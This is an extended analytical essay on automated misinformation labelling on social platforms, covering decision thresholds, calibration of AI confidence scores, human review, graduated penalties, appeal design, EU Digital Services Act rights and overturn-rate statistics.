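The threshold depends only on the ratio of C1 to C2, so neither needs an absolute value. In He and colleagues' first experiment, readers' trust in a headline fell by 0.96 points after a wrong "False" verdict and by 0.78 after a correct one. Using those figures as C1 and C2 gives a rough starting threshold of 0.55. This leaves out the effects on the author, so the real threshold should be higher, but nobody has measured by how much.

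An operator can also use the formula to work out what an existing threshold implies. A threshold of 0.95 implies that a false label is 19 times as bad as a miss. If the people who chose 0.95 wouldn't defend that ratio, they should change the threshold.

### When a score of 80% means something else

The rule needs calibrated scores, so that about 80% of the posts scored at 80% are false. Asking a language model how sure it is won't produce calibrated scores. According to *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models' stated confidence differed from their actual accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average. The gap was 3 to 11 points for confidence calculated from the models' internal probabilities and then corrected against known answers.

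Matching software produces a similarity score, not the probability that a label is correct. The operator can convert the score into that probability by sampling matches at each level of similarity and checking what share deserved the label.

The earlier test for group bias compares how often each group's posts at the threshold are false, so it also checks calibration for each language or community. About 250 posts per group are enough to estimate the share that are false to within five percentage points. Calibration matters less for posts with much higher or lower scores, because a small error there wouldn't change the decision.

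Suppose the check finds that 80% of English posts scored at 80% are false, but only 60% of Romanian ones. Labelling 1,000 Romanian posts with that score would produce 400 wrong labels. If a wrong label does four times as much harm as a miss, those 400 do as much harm as 1,600 misses, while leaving all the posts unlabelled would cause only 600. The operator should raise the Romanian cut-off to the score at which 80% of Romanian posts are false. If no score is that reliable, the software shouldn't label Romanian posts without human review.

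Calibration also degrades over time. If the base rate of false posts falls from 2% to 0.5% after an election and nothing else changes, a post that previously had an 80% chance of being false now has only about a 50% chance. Software that still scores such posts at 80% will label many accurate ones.

Good calibration isn't enough by itself, because a well-calibrated confidence score can still be poor at telling true statements from false ones. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of measuring a model's confidence on the same true and false statements in eight languages. The paper's own method had a calibration error of about 16 points in English and only 6 in Hindi and Thai. But when given one true and one false statement, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, it scored the true one higher 78% of the time in English, 60% in Thai and 58% in Hindi.

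Both results can be true because a program that scores every statement at 50% is perfectly calibrated on a test that is half false, even though it doesn't distinguish true statements from false ones. With a threshold of 80%, it would never label anything. An operator who looked only at calibration might conclude that Hindi was the platform's best-served language, even though Hindi readers were getting almost no labels.

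### Abstaining and asking a person

Sending a post to a reviewer is worthwhile when the review costs less than the expected harm of either labelling the post or leaving it alone. The harm grows with the number of people who see the post, but the cost of a review doesn't. The table uses invented assumptions, in which a false label on a typical post does 4 units of harm, a miss does 1, a review costs the equivalent of 0.2, and reviewers are always right.

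| Audience | Leave alone | Send to a reviewer | Label automatically |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of typical | Below 80% | Never | Above 80% |
| Typical | Below 20% | 20% to 95% | Above 95% |
| Ten times typical | Below 2% | 2% to 99.5% | Above 99.5% |

A person should review almost every doubtful post with a large audience, but the software can decide alone on posts that hardly anyone sees.

Real reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the range where they are worth asking. They can also be slow. Nobody reviewed the Duterte video in the seven days it spent in Meta's queue. The operator therefore needs a rule for posts that no one reviews in time, such as going back to the 80% threshold after a few hours.

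A language model fact-checker has to detect its own uncertainty before it can pass a claim on, and recent models differ enormously in this ability. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. A high rate means that a model often guesses instead of declining to answer. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the test, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

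The test asks models to recall facts, whereas a fact-checker can search and only has to judge a claim, so these aren't error rates for labels. Still, a model that guesses when its memory fails may also guess when a search finds nothing, which would put a true story from a small town at risk of a wrong label.

On the test, a wrong answer cancels out a right one and a refusal doesn't change the score, so a model scores best by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure. That threshold is too low for an operator who wants 80%. The operator also has to retest whenever the model changes, because a new version can guess far more or less often than the old one.

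Letting a model abstain doesn't guarantee fewer mistakes. Yang (2026), in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation*, gave GPT-5.4 search tools and the option of answering "uncertain" on 95 claims. It answered "uncertain" on six and got two of the other 89 wrong (97.8% accuracy). The same model with ordinary web search had to answer all 95 and also made two mistakes. Abstaining left six claims without a verdict and didn't reduce the number of mistakes, although 95 claims are too few to be conclusive, and a model that gets nearly everything right has few errors to avoid. An operator should run the same comparison on harder claims, forcing a verdict on each one the model declined to judge and counting how many it gets wrong.

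It may help to separate weak evidence from low confidence. *R2VC* (2026) describes a system that gives no verdict if either the strength of the evidence or the system's calibrated confidence falls below a set level. A model would fail the evidence check if it had high confidence that a story was invented but had found no page that contradicts it.

### Fitting the consequence to the certainty

A platform can apply some measures without applying them all. A mistaken strike does more harm than a mistaken note, so the formula gives each measure its own threshold. The harm ratios below are invented, and a "miss" here means the benefit lost by withholding that measure.

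| Measure | Cost of a mistake, compared with a miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A note that adds a fact without a verdict | Equal | 50% |
| A "False" label | 4 times | 80% |
| Demotion | 9 times | 90% |
| A strike against the account | 49 times | 98% |

Under this scheme, a post with an 85% chance of being false would get a label but not be demoted. If the platform's rules combine a label with a steep demotion, as Meta's do for posts rated False, the label also has to meet the stricter threshold for demotion.

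By temporarily demoting suspected posts, Meta applies one of the stronger measures when it is least certain. A demotion that waits for a fact-checker may come too late to matter, but an author who gets no notice can't object. Such demotions should be short and end automatically if nobody reviews the post.

A label's wording can also reduce the harm done when the label is wrong. In December 2025 the American fact-checking organisation Lead Stories sent Meta's Oversight Board a proposal, *Reduce, Remove, See Why*, about labels that software copies from one post to another. Lead Stories wants these labels to make clear that the match was automatic, give the correct information first, leave open the possibility of a mistake, and avoid words such as "False" and "Fact Check". One suggested label reads "This photo was taken in 1984, not last week", followed by the fact-checker's name. Under the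 design that Lead Stories criticises, readers need two clicks to reach the false post and three to reach the true information.

A label of this kind on the G7 photograph might have read: "A version of this photo with Jair Bolsonaro in Trump's chair is fake. Software matched this post automatically and may be wrong." Readers could have seen that Trump was in the chair and ignored the label. The actual label, "False information", gave them nothing to compare with the photograph.

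Lead Stories offers no test results, and it has an interest in the matter because it hopes milder labels will bring fact-checkers less abuse. Some existing evidence points the other way. Horne found that warnings attributed to AI were modestly more persuasive than other warnings, so marking a match as automatic might make readers trust it more. The chatbot experiments also showed that readers react unpredictably to uncertain wording.

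Milder wording justifies a lower threshold for labeling only if it reduces the harm of false labels by a larger proportion than it reduces the benefit of correct ones. If it halves both, the threshold stays the same. A platform could test this by randomly showing people the old or new wording on both correct and mistaken matches, then asking whether they believe the post. I expect stating the specific fact, which readers can check, to work better than a general admission that the software may be wrong, but there appears to be no published test comparing the two.

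A different risk with mild notes is that people add them too freely. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, collected 6,519 notes that Meta displayed in the month before the US midterms. About a quarter concerned politics, and many of the notes gave unnecessary context or opinions instead of checking a fact. Such a note may do little harm to any one author, but readers who see many of them have less reason to read later notes.

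### Narrowing a gap between groups

When accurate posts from one group get more false labels, the operator can improve the software's data, bring in reviewers who know the group, or change the threshold.

Better data can reduce both false labels and missed posts while holding everyone to the same standard. This requires collecting accurate posts in the language or dialect, which fact-checkers' archives mostly lack, and giving the model more local news to search. Collecting this material is slow, and a small community may never produce enough examples. Srey and colleagues tried a shortcut. They adjusted a model so that its scores for claims in another language moved closer to its stronger scores for the same claims in English. The model got better at telling true claims from false ones without anyone having to judge claims in the other language. This method can't help much with local claims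 that no English source has covered, such as the result of a lead test in a Romanian town.

Local reviewers know which phrases are jokes and which small newspapers are reliable, so they can correct errors that no available data would fix. They can also start work long before a new dataset is ready. But each post they review costs money, and in a small community a reviewer may know the author or belong to a rival faction. Assigning two reviewers from different factions to each post helps counter the rivalry but doubles the cost.

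Changing the threshold is quick and easy, but it can mean two quite different things. One is the Romanian correction above, which changes the score at which the software acts so that a label requires the same 80% probability in every language. It is hard to see a good objection to that, since it only repairs a faulty measurement.

The more controversial version requires a higher probability of falsehood before labelling one group's posts, to equalise false positive rates. Its supporters can cite the earlier argument for equal rates, and add that people who post the truth shouldn't have to wait years for better data. But most of the harm falls on readers. Suppose the operator raises one group's threshold from 80% to 90%, and this removes 1,000 labels from posts that average an 85% chance of being false. The change prevents 150 wrong labels and leaves 850 more false posts unlabelled. Even if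 a wrong label counts as four times as harmful as an unlabelled false post, the change avoids 600 units of harm and adds 850. If readers mostly follow people from their own group, the group with the higher threshold bears most of the added harm.

A separate threshold also requires the platform to know who belongs to the group, which is often as hard for the platform as for an auditor, and people could imitate the favoured group to escape labels. If the groups are political, a platform that openly required more proof against one party would have trouble persuading people outside that party that its labels were fair. Separate probability standards make most sense as a temporary measure, with a set end date, when false labels on a group's posts do unusual harm.

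### Trying out a rule before it goes live

An operator can run a new labelling rule silently while the old one stays in force, as Meta does with new moderation software. Reviewers learn most from the posts on which the two rules disagree. Suppose they judge 300 posts that only the new rule would label and find that 210 are false. The new rule would catch those 210 but wrongly label the 90 accurate ones. If one wrong label counts as much as four missed false posts, the 90 mistakes outweigh the gain. The new rule's overall precision might still look high, because the old rule would have applied most of the same labels.

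The trial has to keep its labels hidden from all users. X lets some users see proposed Community Notes before approval, and Columbia Journalism Review describes a draft note that wrongly said an MSNBC video of large crowds in Boston was from 2017, when it showed a recent "No Kings" protest. X never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post that has since disappeared, and people accused MSNBC of manipulation.

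Even a successful trial won't include every future rumour, so the operator also needs to track complaints about each fact-check and automatically stop new labels when the number jumps. If labels normally draw two complaints per thousand, a fact-check with 5,000 labels should draw about ten. Chance alone would produce 20 or more about three times in a thousand, so a platform that set the limit at 20 and watched 10,000 such fact-checks would get around 35 false alarms. With a limit of 25, the expected number of false alarms would be less than one.

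A pause triggered by complaints might have stopped the labels on accurate reports of the Kyiv fire within hours. But organised groups could also use it to protect a false post by complaining together until the labelling stops. The pause should therefore stop only new labels, and the operator should immediately send a sample of the existing ones to reviewers, who can restart the rule if the labels are correct. Complaints from unconnected accounts should count for more than a burst from accounts that follow one another. Since some groups rarely complain, the operator should also pause a rule when the posts labelled under one fact-check stop resembling each other.

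### The price of caution

Every safeguard described so far leaves more false posts unlabeled, at least for a while. That number can become large under Community Notes, which requires opposing raters to agree.

NewsGuard found in October 2026 that X had left 93.1% of posts making false US midterm claims unflagged, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026). Thirteen of the posts carried notes, which implies a sample of about 188. The Straits Times reports that Musk had promoted at least four of the false claims, and none of those posts had a note.

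The gap is wider on Instagram. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up posts that AFP's US bureau had debunked since April 2025 and found notes on 3.0% of those on Instagram, compared with 20.5% of those on X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York. Meta replied that its programme is new and that it now labels twice as many US posts per day as it did with fact-checkers. The low coverage and the increase in labels can both be true, since volunteers may be writing many notes about other things.

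The two figures for X, 20.5% and about 7%, come from different samples. NewsGuard looked only at election claims, on which raters from opposing sides are least likely to agree. Neither sample was random, so neither figure measures recall across the whole platform.

Notes also arrive late. ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation, found a median delay of more than 15 hours between a misleading post and a helpful note, but most people who see a post see it within hours. A study in Nature Communications found that displaying a note cut a post's later spread by 61.2% on average, but reduced total engagement across the system by only an estimated 14.9%, according to EconoTimes' *X Accounted for 55% of Tracked Midterm False-Claim Appearances, NewsGuard Says* (2026). The delay may explain much of the difference between these two results.

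Often somebody has already written an accurate correction. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH, 2024) found that X never showed 74% of accurate notes on US election misinformation. DiResta, in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, followed 60 proposed notes on one false rumour that eventually reached the president. Fifty-one were accurate, and eight argued without proof that the rumour was true. X displayed none of the 60. Most had plenty of ratings, but the raters disagreed.

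The requirement for agreement kept eight inaccurate notes off the site. If X had shown all 60 notes, and each of the nine inaccurate ones had done four times as much harm as an accurate one did good, the total harm would have been 36 and the total benefit 51. By that rough count, X was too cautious about this rumour. But the count makes showing every note look better than it would be, because several notes may have been on the same post, and because partisans would soon write many more bad notes if X dropped the requirement.

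## Building an appeal process

The person who wrote a post is often best placed to spot a false label on it. She knows whether she took the photograph in it herself, and whether she was repeating a rumour or mocking it. An appeal process can use that knowledge only if she learns about the label, understands what the platform says is wrong with the post, and reaches someone with the power to remove the label.

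Meta's procedure for disputing a fact-check shows the choices involved in designing an appeal process. The rules described here come from a 2024 version of Instagram's help page. Meta's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2025 confirms that authors can still dispute a rating or submit a correction, but it doesn't restate the deadlines, so Meta may have changed them.

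### The notice

An author can't contest an accusation she can't identify. Suppose someone accurately posts that the city's water failed its lead test, and software matches the post to a fact-check about schools. A useful notice might read:

> Software matched your post to a fact-check of the claim that "every school in the city has lead in its water". The matching sentence in your post is "Our city's water failed its lead test in March." We have added a label and are showing the post to fewer people. You can appeal until 4 June.

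The author can see immediately that these are different claims. If the label read only "False information", she would have to guess. The *Reason* writer could respond to the label on the mask article because the label linked to the fact-check.

Speed also matters because posts get most of their views early. According to its *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* report for the same period, TikTok notifies users within seconds or a few minutes when it removes or restricts a video, bans an account, or limits a feature or earnings. Each message names the violation and offers a "disagree" option. TikTok's list of actions that trigger a notice doesn't include labels, although TikTok puts a banner on some videos that fact-checkers couldn't verify and may stop recommending those videos.

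### The form

The form should ask why the label is wrong, because different answers need different reviewers.

| The author's reason | Who can decide | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| "My post doesn't make this claim" | Any trained reviewer | The post beside the claim that the fact-checker rated |
| "I was correcting it, quoting it or joking" | A reviewer who knows the language and community | The whole post in context |
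| "The claim is true" | A fact-checker | The author's evidence |
| "Your rules exempt this post" | Someone who applies the platform's rules | The exemption, such as Meta's for opinions and politicians' speech |
| "I have corrected the post" | Any trained reviewer | The old and new versions |

Reviewers could settle many appeals of the first kind in a minute or two, without waiting for a fact-checker to research anything.

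Meta's form separates corrections from disputes, but every dispute has the same requirements. The author has to explain why the rating is inaccurate and link to a supporting source. This suits disagreements about facts, but it works poorly when the system has matched a post to the wrong fact-check. When Facebook labelled Ukrainians' accurate reports of the Kyiv fire false, they mainly needed someone to compare their posts with AFP's article. Meta also allows only one request per rating, so an author who sends the wrong kind of evidence may not get another chance. An operator could allow a second request if the author has new information.

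People who delete the post lose even their first chance to appeal, because fact-checkers can't process a dispute about a deleted post. The strike also stays on the account. Full Fact's *How we suggest people on Facebook and Instagram correct posts* warns users about this, but someone who has just received a false-information notice may well delete the post before reading the rules. If the operator saves a copy of each post when labelling it, as it should anyway to measure errors, the author can still appeal using the copy.

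### Who decides

On Meta's platforms, the fact-checker that rated a post also handles disputes about the rating. That fact-checker already knows the evidence and can act quickly, as Science Feedback did when it withdrew its rating of the *Reason* article. But people tend to defend their own judgements, and John Stossel says Climate Feedback kept its label on his video even after its editors agreed with him. A different person should decide the appeal, and the first fact-checker can supply the evidence. If the author disputes the facts, that person should ideally come from a different organisation.

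If several organisations have rated a post, Meta sends the dispute to all of them and keeps the restrictions until every one has changed its rating. If three organisations had wrongly rated a post, and each independently corrected 90% of its mistakes, Meta would lift the restrictions only 73% of the time. In practice the three decisions would probably be related, which would raise that figure, but the rule still favours keeping the label.

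Meta's role in appeals is unclear. Instagram tells users that either a fact-checker or Meta may change a rating, while Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* states that "Meta does not make changes to ratings". Perhaps Meta corrects its software's bad matches and leaves the underlying ratings to the fact-checkers. That would be sensible, but authors shouldn't have to guess at it when they have only one request and a few days to file it.

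### Deadlines, and what happens in the meantime

Authors have seven days from the notice to dispute a rating on Instagram or Threads, and Meta doesn't guarantee that it will process later requests. TikTok allows 180 days. Meta's fact-checkers try to answer within three business days. Meta automatically rejects requests that nobody has processed after 14 days, so a dispute can fail just because the fact-checker is busy.

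An operator could instead lift the label when the deadline passes. Which default does less harm depends on who appeals. On the earlier platform with a 2% base rate, 16,000 labels are right and 9,800 are wrong. Suppose authors appeal 5% of the wrong labels (490) and 1% of the right ones (160). If nobody reviews any of these appeals in time, granting them all is better, because it removes the label from 160 false posts, while rejecting them all leaves 490 accurate posts labelled.

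Once people learn that labels are lifted when reviews are late, though, more people whose posts are false will appeal. If a wrong label does four times as much harm as a missed post, granting late appeals is the better rule until appeals against correct labels exceed 1,960, or about 12% of all correct labels. Facebook may already be past that point, since only about 10% of appeals against its demotions for "likely misinformation" succeed. If those appeal decisions are correct, people appeal nine deserved demotions for every mistaken one, and lifting demotions by default when reviews are late would do more harm than good.

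Different penalties can follow different rules during an appeal. The operator can delay a strike until the appeal is over, because postponing a 90-day penalty by a week does little harm. Postponing demotion is riskier, since a false post could get most of its views during the wait. The operator can keep the demotion in place and have reviewers start with the appealed posts that are gaining views fastest. It can also add a line to the label telling readers that the author disputes it.

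Appeals often take too long to save a post's audience. Meta reports the median time for appeals against Facebook's demotions in each of the 30 countries of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). In 22 of them, the median was between 128 and 135 hours, or about five and a half days. It was 56 days in Spain and 65 days in Italy.

The medians are nearly identical even though the appeals came from countries with different languages and fact-checkers. This looks more like an automatic timer or a fixed schedule than thousands of separate reviews, but Meta doesn't explain it. The waits in Italy and Spain are also much longer than 14 days, so Meta has either dropped its automatic rejection or doesn't apply it to these appeals.

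### What people want from an appeal

Being able to appeal may not make people feel more fairly treated. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020), Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios ran a large online experiment on automated moderation, comparing several forms of appeal with no appeal. None of the appeals made participants see the decision as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control. Some participants used their appeals to object to automated moderation itself or to inconsistent enforcement, which reviewing one post again can't fix.

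The experiment measured people's opinions of the process, not how many errors it corrected, so its results are no reason to drop appeals. They do suggest that satisfaction surveys are a poor way to judge appeals. *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) considered paid contractors, algorithms, expert panels and juries of users, and concluded that people who disagree with the outcome will challenge any process.

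*Contestability For Content Moderation* (Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes nine workshops in which 33 participants designed better ways to contest moderation decisions. The participants were artists, LGBTQ+ people or people of colour, all groups that moderation had harmed before. Their ideas were mostly about having people like themselves involved in decisions, getting better communication, and being treated with compassion. The workshops were too small to show how common these wishes are, but all three are practical. An operator can recruit reviewers from the communities that get the labels, explain decisions properly, and write notices without treating the author as a liar.

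A proper explanation quotes the passage that makes the false claim and responds to the author's evidence. A refusal might read: "You linked to the water company's March results. They show that all 12 sites passed, so the label stays." The author can check this and point out if the results cover a different city. TikTok gave no comparable explanation when it rejected the charity Full Fact's appeal over a video the charity had made about misinformation.

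People also want the fault fixed for others. Vaccaro and colleagues describe how Facebook, which then required real names, suspended Lance Brown Eyes and other Native Americans because its software flagged their surnames as fake. Many appealed individually, and Facebook restored Brown Eyes's name, but it did not change the automated system until the community went to the press. Reviewers who keep reversing the same kind of label therefore need a way to get the software changed.

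### Rights in the European Union

Three articles of the DSA require much of this. Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a post for being illegal or breaking its terms must give its reasons. It must identify the rule, the facts it relied on and any use of automation, and tell the user how to challenge the decision. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform for free. The platform must answer with reasons and reverse unjustified decisions without undue delay. Under Article 21, users can take the dispute to a certified independent body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. Small companies are exempt from Articles 20 and 21.

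Article 20 also forbids platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. A language model could compare the post with the fact-check and draft an answer, but staff would have to take responsibility for it. It is less clear how closely they must review each complaint. Meta's report gives a median time of about two minutes for appeals against Facebook removals in France, but doesn't explain what staff did in that time.

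It is unclear whether these rights cover a label alone. The articles apply to measures that restrict a post's "visibility", and Article 17 lists demotion as an example. A small notice under a post that everyone can still see is hard to describe as a restriction. But a warning screen hides the post until the reader taps through, and the European Commission's public database of moderation decisions lets platforms record labelling as a type of visibility restriction. A platform could also argue that a fact-checked post doesn't break its terms, in which case the articles wouldn't apply.

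The question matters less for Meta's labels because nearly all of them come with demotion or at least exclusion from recommendations. Meta already counts complaints about its fact-check demotions in its DSA reports. An author has the weakest claim when the label doesn't reduce the post's reach, or when it is a Community Note, since the platform can reply that the note came from its users rather than its rules.

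Platforms that sign Commitment 24 of the EU's disinformation code promise to tell users when they have "labelled, demoted or otherwise enforced on" a user's posts or accounts. They also promise to give reasons, allow an appeal, and reverse the action without undue delay if the complaint is justified. Platforms choose which of the code's commitments to sign. Meta and TikTok both report on Commitment 24, but X left the code in 2023.

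The reports show that a platform can meet this requirement loosely. Signatories are supposed to publish the number of enforcement actions, appeals and results, yet neither Meta nor TikTok gives separate figures for labels. Meta refers readers to another entry in its report for details of its appeal procedure, but that entry explains how to report someone else's post.

Outside the EU, users are largely limited to the platforms' own appeal systems, according to Courthouse News' *Big Tech’s moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe’s appeals system*. When Nataliia Shknieieva, who was in Sydney, got a false label on her post about the Kyiv monastery, she could ask for a review through Meta. If she had lived in Berlin, she could also have complained under the DSA about any demotion, then gone to an outside body. In the United States there is no fact-checker to ask, and an author who objects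 to a Community Note mostly has to hope that enough contributors rate it unhelpful.

### Review by an outside body

Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, is one of the bodies certified under Article 21. Its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* covers more than 24,000 disputes, about half of them eligible. The Centre decided 10,285 disputes in two very different ways.

| Type of decision | Number | Result |
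|---|---|---|
| The Centre examined the post or account | 2,907 | It overturned 1,714 (59%) and upheld 1,193 |
| The platform didn't supply the material | 7,378 | The user won by default |

The 59% figure is of little use for judging misinformation labels because it covers every kind of rule, and many of the disputes came from people who wanted a platform to take down someone else's post. The Centre overturned 52% of the removals it examined. Only 12 of those removals were for misinformation, and the Centre appears to have upheld all 12, since misinformation comes last in a chart ordered by how often the user won.

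The Centre also examined 310 posts that platforms had left up after someone reported them as misinformation, and agreed with the platform on 214 (69%). The Centre judges whether a decision followed the platform's own rules, which may allow a false post to stay up, so the 69% doesn't measure how many of the posts were true. The Centre may therefore be the wrong place for an author to argue that a fact-checker got the facts wrong.

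Since March 2026 the Centre has accepted disputes about restrictions such as warning screens and demotions, which should allow many authors with fact-check labels to appeal. It hasn't yet published results for these disputes.

Winning may change little, because the Centre took 65 days on average, too long to help a post about current events, and platforms can ignore its decisions and often do. Of the more than 1,000 cases brought by three civil society groups, mostly about hateful posts that platforms had left up, the Centre knows of only a handful in which the platform acted on its decision. Platforms do sometimes comply, as TikTok did with a recommendation to restore a Romanian user's post and remove the strike. For an author with a false label, outside review is probably most useful against lasting penalties such as strikes.

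Default decisions can also make platforms look worse than the evidence justifies. Platforms lost 59% of the cases the Appeals Centre examined, but 88% of its cases if defaults count as losses. Missing material probably also accounts for much of the 85.5% loss rate that Maynard calculates in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* for the 7,770 disputes that outside bodies decided in the second half of 2025.

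### Results inside the platforms

Far more people complain to the platform itself. Maynard, a blogger, added up the largest platforms' own figures from their DSA reports for the second half of 2025. The platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million internal complaints. The total includes shops such as the fashion retailer SHEIN, which reversed 93.5% of contested decisions, presumably mostly about products. YouTube reversed 9.6% and TikTok 46.2%.

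The reports from Meta and TikTok under the disinformation code are more relevant. Meta's figures cover the EEA and TikTok's cover the EU, both for the second half of 2025.

| Measure | Number | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok removals for misinformation | 218,163 | 62,111 (28%) | 45,307 | 73% |
| Facebook removals | Over 3.4 million | Over 3,000 (0.1%) | 2,081 | About two-thirds |
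| Instagram removals | Over 160,000 | Over 9,300 (6%) | 8,744 | About 94% |
| Facebook demotions | Over 7.2 million | Over 120,000 (1.7%) | 11,823 | About 10% |
| Instagram demotions | Over 38,000 | Over 2,900 (8%) | 275 | About 9% |

Meta's removals include posts from fake accounts, attempts to interfere with voting, and harmful health misinformation. People who run fake accounts seldom have a good case, which may be why Facebook gets so few appeals. Meta also demotes "likely misinformation", but doesn't explain whether that means posts fact-checkers rated, posts its software suspected, or both.

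TikTok's figures are the most troubling. Appeals reversed the equivalent of about a fifth of all its misinformation removals, and their 73% success rate is well above the 46.2% that Maynard reports for TikTok complaints of every kind. Facebook's demotions show the opposite pattern. The success rates are consistent with two explanations. TikTok may remove too many videos and correct its mistakes readily, while Meta demotes more accurately. Or Meta's reviewers may be more reluctant to admit mistakes.

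### Why the overturn rate misleads

The overturn rate, the share of decided appeals in which the platform reverses its decision, depends at least as much on who appeals as on how often labels are wrong. In the earlier example, the platform has 9,800 wrong labels and 16,000 right ones, and authors appeal against 5% of the wrong labels and 1% of the right ones. Suppose reviewers grant 90% of appeals against wrong labels and 10% of appeals against right ones.

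The reviewers reverse 441 of the 490 wrong labels that are appealed and 16 of the 160 right ones. That is 457 reversals in 650 appeals, an overturn rate of 70%, while the true share of wrong labels is 38%. The other 9,359 wrong labels, over 95% of the total, remain in place.

The next table keeps the labels and the reviewers the same and changes only how easy it is to appeal.

| | Form is hard to find | As above | Form is easy to use |
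|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels appealed | 1% (98) | 5% (490) | 20% (1,960) |
| Right labels appealed | 0.1% (16) | 1% (160) | 10% (1,600) |
| Labels reversed | 90 | 457 | 1,924 |
| Overturn rate | 79% | 70% | 54% |
| Wrong labels left in place | 99% | 95.5% | 82% |

The easy form corrects 20 times as many wrong labels as the hidden one, but its overturn rate is much lower. A regulator who penalised high overturn rates would be right to penalise the platform that hid its form, but would be doing so because of its rate, not because it hid the form. If the regulator also took a low rate as proof of accurate labelling, a platform could earn praise by refusing good appeals. If reviewers granted only 10% of the deserving appeals in the middle column, their overturn rate would be 10%, about the same as Facebook's for demotions.

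Checking a random sample of labels measures errors without depending on who chooses to appeal. To check the appeal process itself, the operator should have new reviewers re-examine a random sample of refused appeals without seeing the first decision. If Meta did this for 400 refused Facebook appeals, it could estimate the share that were wrongly refused to within about five percentage points.

### Who appeals

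An appeal process can treat every appeal alike and still leave groups that rarely appeal with more uncorrected errors. In these reports, Meta and TikTok break appeals down by country but not by politics, ethnicity or age.

Successful appeals are an unreliable measure of an automated system's mistakes because they depend on how often users appeal. In the second half of 2025, Finnish users appealed about 5% of Facebook's demotions and Romanian users appealed 0.7%. About 11% of the appeals succeeded in each country, so Facebook reversed roughly 1 in 170 demotions in Finland and 1 in 1,260 in Romania. This sevenfold difference came from the appeal rates, so it isn't evidence that Facebook's software was more accurate in Romania.

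On TikTok, the two countries' appeal rates for misinformation removals were almost the same, at 30% and 31%, so a Romanian reluctance to complain doesn't seem to explain the difference on Facebook. Facebook's notice or form may work less well in Romanian, or more of the demoted Romanian posts may be copies that people shared in passing and didn't care to defend.

To tell these explanations apart, an operator can have reviewers check a random sample of labels, then measure what share of the authors whose posts were wrongly labeled appealed. If authors appealed 10% of the wrong labels on Finnish posts but 2% of those on Romanian posts, the operator could ask some of those who didn't appeal whether they saw the notice, understood it and knew they could object.

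Language can also be a barrier in appeals outside the platform. Appeals Centre Europe handles posts in most EU languages, but people have to fill in its form in Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Polish or Spanish.

### Abuse of appeals

Some people appeal every label, even correct ones, and their appeals delay everyone else's. Article 23 of the DSA lets platforms temporarily stop handling complaints from someone who frequently files manifestly unfounded ones, after a warning. Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, of which YouTube made 1.52 million. In the same period, YouTube decided about 7 million complaints and reversed fewer than 10% of them. YouTube may receive an extraordinary number of manifestly unfounded appeals, or it may be treating ordinary failed appeals as manifestly unfounded. We can't tell which from these totals.

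The power to suspend people for filing baseless appeals can hurt people with good cases. If software keeps matching a journalist's accurate posts to the same faulty fact-check, and the same reviewer keeps defending it, she will lose several appeals in a row and start to look like she is abusing the appeal process. To prevent that, an operator can count all her appeals about one fact-check as a single complaint, and require a second reviewer to agree that her appeals were baseless before suspending her.

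A fee, even a small refundable one, could also deter an author with a strong case who doubts that anyone will read it. Appeals Centre Europe once charged users €5, refundable if they won, to prevent abuse, according to its *Navigating disputes with ease*. It now charges nothing.

Meta's fact-checkers don't have to answer requests that contain harassment, hate speech or threats. They are entitled to that protection, but an abusive author can still be right about the label. Software could hide the abuse and show the fact-checker only the argument and the link to the evidence.

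## Undoing a wrong label

A successful appeal corrects the label on one post. If software copied the same wrong verdict to thousands of others, those posts stay labelled, and the software may keep labelling new ones. The operator therefore has to correct the underlying verdict or rule, then repair its effects on every post, author and reader it reached.

### One cartoon, 215 appeals

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing in Colombia, a Facebook user posted a cartoon that imitated the crest of the national police and showed three officers beating someone on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed it because a reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a "bank" for criminal organisations. A bank is a collection of fingerprints that the software uses to find copies of material Meta's reviewers have already judged.

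The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that 215 people appealed against removals of the cartoon and 210 succeeded, but the picture stayed in the bank, where it could trigger more removals. Meta rejected the appeal of the user whose case reached the Board, and changed its reason for the removal from its rules on dangerous organisations to its rules on inciting violence. It later admitted that both decisions were wrong.

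The removals and successful appeals had triggered an alert to Meta's engineers around the time Meta removed the user's post. A month later, the image was still in the bank. Meta reversed all the remaining removals, along with the resulting strikes and account limits, only after the Board selected the case.

The Board called the number of removals significant even for a company of Meta's size, but Meta barred it from publishing the figure. 215 appeals would mean 4,300 removals if one author in 20 appealed, or 43,000 if one in 200 did.

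Meta could have spotted the mistake long before the 215th appeal. If reviewers wrongly grant one in ten appeals against correct decisions, and make their mistakes independently, the first five appeals against a correct decision would all succeed only once in 100,000 times. Reviewers looking at the same picture may make the same mistake, which would make this more likely, but five successful appeals in a row are still reason enough to pause the software and check.

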